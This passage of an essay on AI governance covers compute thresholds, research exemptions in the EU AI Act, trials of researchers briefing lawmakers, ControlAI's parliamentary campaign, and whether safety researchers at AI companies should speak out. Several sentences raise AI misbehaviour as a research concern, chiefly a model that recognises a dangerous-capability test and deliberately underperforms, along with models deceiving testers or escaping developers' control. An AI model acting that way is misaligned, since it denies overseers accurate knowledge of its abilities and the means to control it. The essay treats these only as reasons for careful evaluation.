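where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 10^26. A project of that size is also hard to hide. With A100s running at 40% of their top speed, it would take about 25,000 of them a year.

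Someone who follows the research would know that a fixed threshold goes out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that needs 10^26 operations today will take an eighth as many in two years, and the developer will no longer have to report it. Companies can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when somebody uses it, which the training total doesn't include. A narrow model that learns mainly from biological sequences could be dangerous with much less training computation, so Biden's order set a limit of 10^23 operations for such models.

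Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then use tests to decide what a company has to do. A person with a good master's degree could explain this to a legislator and help set the filter, but designing the tests takes much more knowledge.

### The AI Act and researchers who publish

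The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts some scientific research. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that researchers may lose this exemption by publishing their work in the usual way.

The exemption applies to AI that researchers develop and put into service solely for science. A researcher puts a system into service by using it themselves or supplying it directly to someone else for its first use. Uploading a model to a public website may instead count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The researcher could then have the same duties as a company. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, these duties include managing risks throughout the system's life, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million. A separate exemption for open-source software does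 not apply to high-risk systems. Yet the main machine learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their models and code so that others can check and extend their results.

The argument depends on how broadly "commercial activity" is read, because a free upload counts as placing a model on the market only if it is part of such an activity. Wernick and Meding want a broad reading, because the Act plainly covers public bodies and many high-risk systems are for use by governments. This seems the weakest step, since an agency that supplies software to the public is in a different position from a student who uploads a model with a paper. The European Commission also describes research before marketing as outside the Act. Wernick and Meding accept that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities, and worry more that cautious university lawyers will discourage publication. No court has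 decided the question, so they have found a serious ambiguity but have not proved that the Act forbids normal practice.

Either way, the drafters did not need a great researcher to foresee the problem, because almost anyone who has submitted a machine learning paper knows that people upload their models. According to Wernick and Meding, the legislators never reviewed the Act's effect on academic research, and early drafts contained no research exemption. In late 2025 the Commission recognised that researchers needed guidance on the exemptions.

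The paper also illustrates that a bridge role doesn't require one person who knows everything. Wernick led the legal analysis, and Meding connected it to machine learning.

### Speaking a field's language

A person in a bridge role needs, among other things, what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans called interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge of a field to discuss its research with the people who do it. In a 2002 paper, they distinguished this from contributory expertise, which is enough to do the research. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending many years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists wrote answers to the same questions, and nine researchers in the field read them without knowing who wrote which. Seven could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the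 physicist.

The test was small, but it suggests that a policy adviser can discuss evaluations intelligently without being able to run one, and that this ability takes longer to acquire than a degree. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans rank knowledge from reading a field's papers below interactional expertise, because papers leave out much of what practitioners know, such as which published results nobody believes. An adviser who can read a machine learning paper but never talks to researchers may sound fluent and still be wrong. The same applies to a former researcher who moved into government four years ago and has lost touch with the field.

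Research on gatekeepers suggests that bridging technical and policy work may require strong technical skills. Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied communication in research and development laboratories and found that a few people in each, the gatekeepers, brought in most of the outside information. They read more than their colleagues, knew more people elsewhere, and passed on what they learned in terms that others could use. They also tended to be among the best technical performers. This doesn't prove that a gatekeeper has to be excellent, since people may prefer to consult their best colleagues. But a government that wants its scientists to trust an adviser should probably care about the adviser's technical reputation.

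Michael Tushman and Ralph Katz (1980) found that the value of gatekeepers depended on the kind of work. In the research division of a large American company, product development projects did better with gatekeepers. Those projects depended on local knowledge and vocabulary that outsiders did not share. Research projects did better when their members talked to outside experts directly.

Most policy work resembles the development projects in Tushman and Katz's study, because every agency has its own procedures and vocabulary. A good intermediary should therefore help with drafting an ordinary rule. When officials need to know whether anyone can detect deception in a new model, they should speak to the people doing the experiments. These predictions are tentative, because the study covered engineers inside one company, and legislators have much less in common with machine learning researchers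 than those engineers had with each other.

### Where a modest degree is enough, and where it isn't

80,000 Hours thinks modest technical credentials are often enough, and the cases so far fit that view. A computer science graduate could explain to a senator's staff what a compute threshold does, and a doctoral student could have warned the EU's legislators about uploaded models.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives another reason to think that top researchers are unnecessary for much of the work. Bommasani observes that a large part of policymaking is quite distant from AI research. He also expects language models to write general summaries of papers as well as people do, but a good policy brief still has to fit the evidence to a particular decision, so its writer needs to know the decision at least as well as the paper.

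The same 80,000 Hours guide makes two exceptions. Technical governance research takes many of the same skills as AI safety research, and deep knowledge of computer hardware or information security is "unusually valuable". The chip rule illustrates the second exception. It also shows that deep experts are not interchangeable, because a leading interpretability researcher might know no more than a good graduate about the links between chips.

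Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues gave a fuller list of tasks in 2024, when they divided technical AI governance into six areas. Pozniak and Sania apply these areas to diplomacy and war in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026).

| Area | What people do | Depth it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Test what a system can do and what harm it might cause | Research level for new tests |
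| Access | Let outsiders examine a system without exposing secrets or private data | Research level for new methods |
| Verification | Check a developer's claims about a system | Research level |
| Security | Protect a system from theft and tampering | Specialist in security |
| Operationalisation | Turn methods into the routine of an institution | Modest, with strong policy skills |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow how AI development and use are changing | Modest to specialist |

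The last column is a judgement based on the nature of the tasks, and assessment shows why some of them are rated at research level. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the model does badly on a set of questions. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have asked in the wrong way or failed to give it useful tools, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. To find out which, the testers might train the model further on similar questions or examine what happens inside it. A high score can also mislead if the questions were in the training data. Someone who has only read about such tests can follow a checklist, but is unlikely to design a new test when the old one stops working.

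Verification can be harder still. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check whether companies were obeying limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect records from a sample of chips, and the company would have to show that its declared training produced them. Making this work without revealing the model takes knowledge of machine learning, chip design and cryptography. Very few people have research-level knowledge of even two of these fields.

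However, some AI research also needs practical policy experience. Pozniak and Sania point out that tests of AI for diplomacy need checking by people who have practised it, because there is often no agreed right answer. They screened almost 80,000 records of research papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 relevant papers, which focused heavily on assessment. More machine learning experts would not be enough to fill that gap.

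Governments hire people with deeper technical expertise when the main job is testing AI models. By 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is some evidence that testing requires such expertise, although the institute also benefits from its staff's reputation because it depends on AI companies for access. A lawmaker's office has no models to test and would use little of what these people know.

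The best reason to move the deepest experts into bridge roles is therefore that they can invent tests and verification methods. But this work is so close to safety research that many of them could do it at a university or a nonprofit, without moving into government. Officials would still need someone on their own staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and a person with interactional expertise can often do that. The chip rule instead needed a hardware specialist with no stake in the sales to read the draft before October 2022.

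## Do lawmakers and the public respond to researchers?

Technical advice can improve a rule only if policymakers take notice of it. Almost all the controlled evidence on whether they do comes from outside AI, from trials that randomly assigned which politicians heard about research.

### An experiment in the US Congress

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 96 congressional offices in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) to either a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or a control group that received publicly available research materials. The study covered child and family policy. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either join the programme or take a standard course on working with policymakers.

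The programme's staff did most of the work of connecting researchers with congressional offices. A policy associate met each office to find out what it was working on and what it needed to know. Staff then found researchers with the right expertise, taught them how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, and arranged the meetings. The researchers did not lobby, but an office might ask for a fact sheet, a speaker at a briefing or comments on the wording of a bill.

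In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them used the language of research. About 23% more offices in the programme than in the control group introduced at least one bill that used this language. Offices in the programme were no more likely to introduce bills on children and families, so the difference was in the wording. The groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

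Only a few offices account for this result. Around 60 introduced a bill with research language. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, roughly 33 of these offices were in the programme and 27 were not if 23% is a relative difference. If it means 23 percentage points, about 35 were in the programme and 25 were not.

The measure was also broad, because coders counted bills that merely called for new research as well as bills that referred to studies, statistics or published findings. Crowley and colleagues did not measure whether the bills were better, whether they passed, or whether any children benefited.

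Staff in the programme valued research as a way of understanding issues 7% more than the control group did. They did not value it more for designing policies or for defending positions they already held. When evaluators test three separate measures of a programme that has no effect, there is about a one-in-seven chance that at least one will look significant, so somebody should repeat this part of the trial before anyone relies on it.

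Bills that cite evidence seem to get further. Crowley and Scott's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health. Those that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. But offices with experienced staff probably cite more evidence and are also better at getting bills passed, so adding a few citations to a weak bill may not help it.

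The work took little of the researchers' time. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier pilot about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering requests from congressional offices. That is an average of less than ten hours each, or about half a percent of a working year. A top safety researcher could do the same amount and remain a full-time specialist if somebody else finds the offices, works out what they need and arranges the meetings.

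### State legislators and Brazilian mayors

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) tested a cheaper method, known as SCOPE, on about 4,000 American state legislators who sat on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three-quarters of the legislators, chosen at random, received up to 75 emails over a year, each linking to a one- or two-page research summary. Each email went out under a researcher's name, and that researcher answered any replies. On average, each summary led to two substantial exchanges, such as a request to meet or to testify.

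Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more social media posts that mentioned the pandemic and used research language. The team estimated this at 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. A computer search for about 200 phrases identified the posts, so the count does not show whether a legislator understood the research or quoted it correctly. Because the control group received no emails, the trial can't separate the effect of a scientist's name from the effect of a short, timely summary, which a legislature's own library could also have sent.

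Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what governments did. In their main experiment, at a convention for Brazilian mayors, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about studies of the simple policy of sending taxpayers a letter to remind them to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked officials in each town whether it sent such letters. In the control group, 32% of towns did, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. About 38% of the invited mayors attended, so every hundred invitations led to about four more towns sending the letters.

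That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but Hjort and colleagues picked reminder letters partly because the policy was cheap and easy to carry out. A Brazilian mayor can adopt it without asking a legislature, and hardly anybody lobbies against it. A law restricting the training of AI models would cost some of the world's richest companies money, and no single official could pass it.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. About three quarters changed their estimates of the programmes' effects after reading it, and the changes were bigger when the study was larger. Politicians can apparently tell stronger evidence from weaker, which is encouraging for anyone who has to explain to a minister why one AI safety test is better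 than another.

An experienced local presenter spoke to the mayors, at an event run by their association. Hjort and colleagues admit that a recommendation alone might have worked just as well as one backed by studies. None of the three teams compared a researcher with someone else presenting the same material. Their trials are good evidence that politicians use research when someone brings it to them in a convenient form, which supports funding intermediaries. They are much weaker evidence that the intermediary should be a leading scientist.

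### What a signature is worth

The most detailed account of how lawmakers respond to briefings on AI comes from ControlAI's campaign. García Martínez, a policy adviser and not a scientist, gave the briefings, and one in three of the lawmakers who attended gave their public support. Around 80% to 85% of those lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot.

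In García Martínez's experience, showing lawmakers what better-known people have signed works better than telling them that AI could cause human extinction. An adviser who makes that claim will probably be asked "How so?" and must then prove it without any scientific standing. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez explains who the scientists are and lets the lawmaker read the list, and some lawmakers remark on seeing Bill Gates there.

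Signing the 2023 statement took each of these people a few minutes, and others have used it for years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and ControlAI was still showing it to lawmakers in 2025. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives the full text that lawmakers now sign, which begins by citing the 2023 statement. Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won Nobel Prizes in 2024, so ControlAI can now tell lawmakers that Nobel laureates signed.

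Like researcher A in the earlier example, the signatories made a policy adviser more productive, and they did so without a meeting. It is hard to think of outside work that would take less time away from research.

But most researchers could not have the same effect. García Martínez has to explain to lawmakers who even Hinton and Bengio are, and the name of an excellent interpretability researcher further down the page only makes the list longer. Hinton and Bengio earned their standing through decades of research, so their example favours specialising first and speaking later, although very few specialists will become as well known.

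Independent scientists can also answer an objection that company heads cannot. Some lawmakers told García Martínez that the heads of AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investment. But people with no such interest have said the same, including Hinton, who left Google so he could speak freely. A university researcher's signature is therefore more persuasive on this point than it would be if the researcher joined a company.

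The only evidence for all this is the account of someone who works for the campaign. García Martínez did not randomly choose which lawmakers saw the list, and was improving the rest of the pitch at the same time, so nobody knows how many would have signed without the famous names.

Research on climate change gives some idea of how the public might respond. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, in which they told some participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants then estimated the agreement more accurately and became slightly more worried, but their support for public action did not increase. AI scientists also agree with each other much less than climate scientists do. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the extinction argument,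 and companies that oppose regulation can cite him to lawmakers.

### From signatures to a bill

According to lgonza, ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three full-time advisers had recruited most of them through more than 160 meetings. About half of the politicians the advisers met who had not already backed the campaign signed afterwards, compared with one in three a year earlier. The rise may reflect a better pitch, AI becoming a bigger political issue, or a difference in how meetings were counted.

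lgonza and a co-author compare this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, needed about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, for a referendum on membership of the European Union, won 87 members of Parliament in a year. The comparison makes ControlAI look very efficient, but its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they chose the campaigns themselves. The campaigns also asked for different things. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and about 200,000 letter-writers for its Big Ask campaign, so it was much less efficient by this measure, yet Parliament passed the climate law it wanted.

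According to the assessment, members of the public on ControlAI's mailing list sent British politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten supporters. Most of the other supporters came from meetings held by three people. None of the three needed to be a scientist, but they relied on what scientists had published and signed.

ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers, while AI companies were talking to ministers, who decide which bills the government will support. Over roughly the same period, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and about one with ControlAI. However, industry has ordinary reasons to meet ministers, and some of those meetings were unrelated to safety.

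The difference became important in September 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), which adds that bills without government backing usually have little chance of becoming law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister in support. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, another member of Parliament, was about to open that debate. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists him among its supporters.

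In under two years, the campaign had gone from unsolicited emails to a draft law and a debate, but it had not changed government policy. The draft would restrict both superintelligence and its "precursors", so somebody has to define a precursor in terms that an inspector could check. If the government ever supports such a law, it will need people who can do technical governance far more than it needs more famous signatories.

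### Whom does the public believe about AI?

Politicians also respond to voters. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random half of New Mexico's legislators the results of a poll of their own districts, and those legislators voted more in line with local opinion than the others did. So if the public believes researchers, a researcher might influence a law by persuading voters, even without meeting a politician.

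Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national panel between 2023 and 2025 about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Overall, AI scientists received the lowest ratings for qualities such as credibility, freedom from bias and willingness to correct mistakes. Walter and colleagues trace the gap mainly to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

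A safety researcher might do better than this average, because warning about unintended consequences is part of the job. But voters may not distinguish researchers who test models for dangerous abilities from those who build them, especially if both work for the same company.

People could trust AI scientists less than climate scientists but still more than anyone else who talks about AI. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked who could be trusted to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers tied with the US military for the most trust, with about half of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in each. That was before most people had used a chatbot, and confidence may have changed a good deal since.

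Fewer studies compare messengers directly. In one online experiment on AI's effects on the environment, a message that stressed the harm increased support for regulation, but whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it made very little difference. If that holds for AI safety too, a good journalist can often address the public in the researcher's place, and the researcher can spend an hour checking the article instead of a week writing it.

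The message may matter more than who delivers it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. ControlAI still got politicians to sign a statement about extinction, but those politicians had a long conversation, saw who else was worried and could ask questions.

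The result is awkward for safety researchers who want to address the public, because their expertise is in whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control, and that subject mobilises people least. Economists have more authority than they do on jobs, as do psychologists on children. A safety researcher who switches to those subjects to win an audience gives up the advantage of expertise.

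### Does advocacy damage a scientist's credibility?

Many scientists fear that people will trust them less if they take a position on policy. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,235 American adults, who each read one of six versions of a post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only gave information, in others he urged action in general terms, and in two he backed a particular policy. Readers found him equally credible in five versions, including the one where he supported limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and less credible only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not change.

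One explanation is that people object mainly to advocacy they disagree with or do not expect. In a second 2017 experiment, which fits this explanation, Lindsey Beall and colleagues asked 2,453 Americans about scientists who spoke on flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and reduced it in one.

Taking sides between political parties looks much more damaging. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and in a later experiment with 4,260 Americans, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told a randomly chosen group about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and were far less likely to request its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, while trust among Biden's supporters hardly rose. Eleonora Alabrese and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual academics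 in 2024. Their American respondents rated academics whose social media posts were politically neutral as the most credible, and those with strong views on either side as less so.

A safety researcher can therefore probably support a testing requirement without much damage to their credibility, but should think hard before endorsing a candidate. The risk may be lower for AI than for climate change, since Walter and colleagues found that people's views of AI scientists depended less on politics than their views of climate scientists did. That could change quickly if one party adopts AI regulation as its cause.

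These experiments measured the opinions of the general public, and legislators may be less forgiving. Scott and colleagues' paper on their trial with state legislators cites earlier work in which policymakers trusted university research more than research from advocacy groups or think tanks. Scott's team also tells researchers in its programmes to avoid partisan language and lobbying. A researcher who becomes an advocate may lose some of the authority that made their advice valuable, which is another reason for García Martínez to ask for the vote while Hinton stays on the list.

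### Why good evidence often changes nothing

Paul Cairney and Kathryn Oliver, who study how governments use research, are among the best-known sceptics about bringing more evidence to politicians. In a 2017 article they argue that scientists wrongly expect policy to work like medicine, where a good trial can settle which treatment to use. A minister has little time and relies on shortcuts such as trusted sources, habit, emotion and gut feeling. Many other people share in the decision, so persuading one of them may change nothing. Oliver also co-authored the Congress trial, so someone can doubt these efforts in general and still think that some methods work.

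Cairney and Oliver distinguish uncertainty from ambiguity. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which research can reduce. Ambiguity means that people understand the problem itself in different ways, so more research may not help. In AI, there is uncertainty about how often a model deceives its testers, and ambiguity about whether AI is mainly a danger to humanity, a threat to jobs or an industry that the country must not lose.

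In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, a ControlAI supporter who is leading the campaign in the House of Lords. Berger wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat and to invest seriously in Britain's own AI capabilities. These requests are consistent, but a minister could meet only the second by spending more on AI development, and an experiment on deceptive models would give the minister no reason to do otherwise.

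Local politics can also outweigh research. Interviewees in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, said political calculation often mattered more than evidence, especially on controversial subjects. Legislators wanted to know how a bill would affect their districts and who opposed it. One interviewee recalled that after the legislature cut its research staff to save money, the only experts left on many subjects were lobbyists. As with the chip rule, independent specialists on the permanent staff would help more than a visiting scientist.

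Even governments that produce their own evidence often ignore it. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 experiments that 30 American cities had run on their letters and messages to residents. The cities adopted only 27% of the tested versions, and the strength of the results made surprisingly little difference. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending that kind of message before the experiment, because then an official only had to change the wording. By the same logic, a regulator that already inspects AI companies will find it fairly easy to add a better test, while one with no inspectors may not use the test at all. Setting up those inspections is ordinary policy work that has to be done first.

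In 2019 Oliver and Cairney reviewed the advice that academics receive on influencing policy, and reduced it to eight recommendations. One is to be "entrepreneurial", which means spotting and using political openings, or to find someone who is. They warn that the advice often hides disagreements about what the problem is, and they want academics to ask whether they should engage at all. For a researcher with rare technical skills and no taste for politics, finding someone else to spot and use political openings is the better option.

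### Careful language

Researchers are trained to qualify what they say, and some people who campaign on AI risk think this makes researchers unpersuasive. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that listeners take their cue from the speaker. In his view, an official will assume a danger is not serious if an expert mentions it as though it were embarrassing. He wants people who are worried to say so plainly.

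García Martínez also argues for speaking plainly. People warned ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording, and they were wrong. García Martínez adds that arguments should be simple because politicians have to defend their position to colleagues and voters in their own words, and will be reluctant to speak about an argument they cannot remember. Detail that would impress a conference audience can therefore make a briefing worse.

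Sometimes the obstacle isn't technical. One parliamentarian assured García Martínez that if a company were building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. García Martínez asked in reply whether boards always prevent harm. An alignment researcher could have asked the same question but would have had no special qualification to do so.

Experiments suggest that some caveats reduce trust more than others. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People trusted a number and its source only slightly less when the number came with a range, but trust fell further when they were told in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the wider research in the same year and found that most kinds of uncertainty did no consistent harm, except for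 disagreement among experts, which usually made people less convinced. AI researchers cannot remove that problem by changing their wording while Hinton and LeCun disagree in public.

Wording can still prevent misunderstandings. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises language technology researchers to explain to reporters what words like "reason" or "predict" mean when applied to a model, since a listener may take them to imply human thought. Wilson also suggests describing the test behind any claim about ability. The advice is sensible, although Wilson did not test whether it persuades anybody.

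Soares's advice is easier to follow for someone who is already certain. A researcher who thinks the danger is possible but unlikely would mislead an official by sounding sure, and might lose the official's trust if a prediction failed. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that such a researcher could instead state the uncertainty as a numerical range and lose very little trust. A committee can also do more with the statement that a test catches between 60% and 80% of deceptive models than with a warning that the test is imperfect.

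## Can a safety researcher inside an AI company speak out and keep influence there?

Unlike Hinton, who left Google, many leading safety researchers still work for the companies they would be criticising. Jan Leike and Chris Olah are at Anthropic, for example, and Anca Dragan is a vice president for safety and alignment at Google. Their jobs let them study models before outsiders can, and persuade colleagues to build them more safely. Some researchers without that access feel their work is less relevant, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

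An AI company employee who talks to a reporter may lose the goodwill of the managers who decide whether to use their safety methods. That could matter far more than the hour the interview takes, which is all a university researcher gives up.

### The argument for taking a public stance

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Buteau and Bagiński, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who work at frontier AI companies but think the race between those companies could well end in human extinction. Many of these people would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Buteau and Bagiński want them to say so publicly, even if they stay in their jobs. They also want influential employees to press their companies to allow such statements without retaliation, and everyone else to doubt the motives of people who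 join a company and keep quiet.

Their main argument is based on the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate goes after a rabbit, even if everyone would rather have the stag.

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to slow down. If both slow down, each values the result at 10. A company that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. Each should then slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. If public statements by one company's staff raise the other company's estimate from 50% to 65%, the other company should switch from racing to slowing down, even though the payoffs are the same. Buteau and Bagiński point out that the United States did not cut its nuclear arsenal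 alone, but people could openly support a joint solution while the country kept building weapons.

Buteau and Bagiński also worry about what happens to employees who stay silent. Someone who joins a company to make it safer may give up one aim after another, each time for a reason that seems sensible. Outsiders can't tell this person from someone who wanted an interesting, well-paid job. Buteau and Bagiński think a public stance would help, because it requires personal sacrifice and is therefore a credible sign of commitment.

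This second argument is weaker. They also want employees to give up as little as possible, and the person with the well-paid job can also make a statement that requires giving up nothing. A critic in the comments on the post added that if the community began to expect such statements, people would feel pressure to say more than they believed. Politicians would then learn less from each statement.

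### What dissent might cost

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he would not do what the post asked. He thinks a ban is politically unrealistic and that governments would probably implement it badly. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one with a better chance. He also doubts that alignment is so hard that only a ban could work.

Nanda did not expect a few more voices to make much difference when people as eminent as Hinton were already speaking out. He thought that even if half of the companies' safety staff demanded a stop, many of the others would sincerely disagree, and politicians would still hear experts contradict each other. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, were willing to ask for everyone to be shut down, including themselves.

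He worried that speaking out would lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and listen to them less. Colleagues who had said nothing would lose influence too, so a researcher who considers only their own career will underestimate the harm. He wasn't afraid of being fired for one statement, since a company that did that would risk creating a martyr.

Nanda says a large company lets employees talk to journalists if it trusts them not to cause damaging headlines, and its press office often demands the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. An employee who uses an interview to attack the industry will probably not get permission for another. Nanda therefore says only things he believes and avoids subjects where he can't say anything worthwhile. He admits that some listeners may wrongly assume he has told them everything he thinks, but he believes the interviews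 are still worth doing.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and reported having said so loudly many times. An OpenAI colleague opposed any pause but supported Gao's freedom to speak. Another thought AI had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, and was happy to be speeding up its development.

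An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable went further than Gao, calling the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and saying a global moratorium lasting decades would probably be an improvement. The employee often said such things inside Anthropic with few social consequences, but did not expect the same at other companies. Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind remembered being afraid to speak publicly, especially at OpenAI, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear.

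These accounts come from a few people who chose to comment, and anyone too frightened to speak would be missing. They still suggest that how much a researcher loses by speaking out depends heavily on the employer.

### What politicians infer from silence

Nate Soares, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute president who wants worried people to speak plainly, replied to Nanda. He argued that politicians see a big difference between an employee who says AI is risky and one who asks the government to shut down every AI company, including their own, because merely calling AI risky could be a request for more funding. He said several elected officials had noticed that company staff never asked for a shutdown, and he thought this left the officials unsure whether the danger was real.

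Soares also objected that companies use the existence of alignment research to justify building dangerous systems. A cheerful podcast about alignment may leave listeners thinking that scientists have the problem under control. He asked only for a brief remark, before or after the technical discussion, that it would be better if everyone stopped. If a company responded by withdrawing the researcher's permission to give interviews, he thought the researcher should challenge the decision, and then perhaps leave and say why.

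Nanda answered that a strict press office doesn't prove that the rest of a company is closed to persuasion. The people who approve interviews have orders to avoid bad publicity, and they rarely choose training methods or set security policy. This seems right about large companies, but it doesn't answer Soares's point about listeners, who will be misled whether or not the press office intends it.

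Soares and Nanda agreed on more than their opening comments suggest. Soares accepted that for a researcher with no public profile, honest attempts to change opinion inside the company are probably better than public statements. Nanda accepted that interviews can create a false impression, though few safety researchers give them. They disagreed mainly about well-known researchers, who can reach the public and whom companies have the most reason to restrain.

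Soares had made the general argument a few months earlier in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). By courage he means naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. One of his examples applies to company staff who are building superintelligence because they believe they will do it better than the next company, but who also think nobody should be allowed to race towards it. He argues that they can say both things.

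His political example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed it in 2024, a friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite conclusion, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were discussing AI regulation in terms of competition with China or protecting big companies, and he thought they had not understood that anyone feared extinction. He admits that the episode fitted both views equally well.

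His better evidence was the response to a blunt book he had co-written on AI extinction. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. People who agree to read a book may also be more open to its message than those who ignore the request.

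### What companies and the law allow

Companies control papers as well as interviews. In 2020 Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru objected and lost her job, although Google said she had resigned. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically important work for six months. These controls affect even researchers who never want to speak publicly, because advocates and officials depend on published experiments.

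Some companies also restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter on the "right to warn" about AI.

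According to The Hill, they asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". The New York Post (2024) reported that they also wanted protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators. They accepted that employees should keep trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

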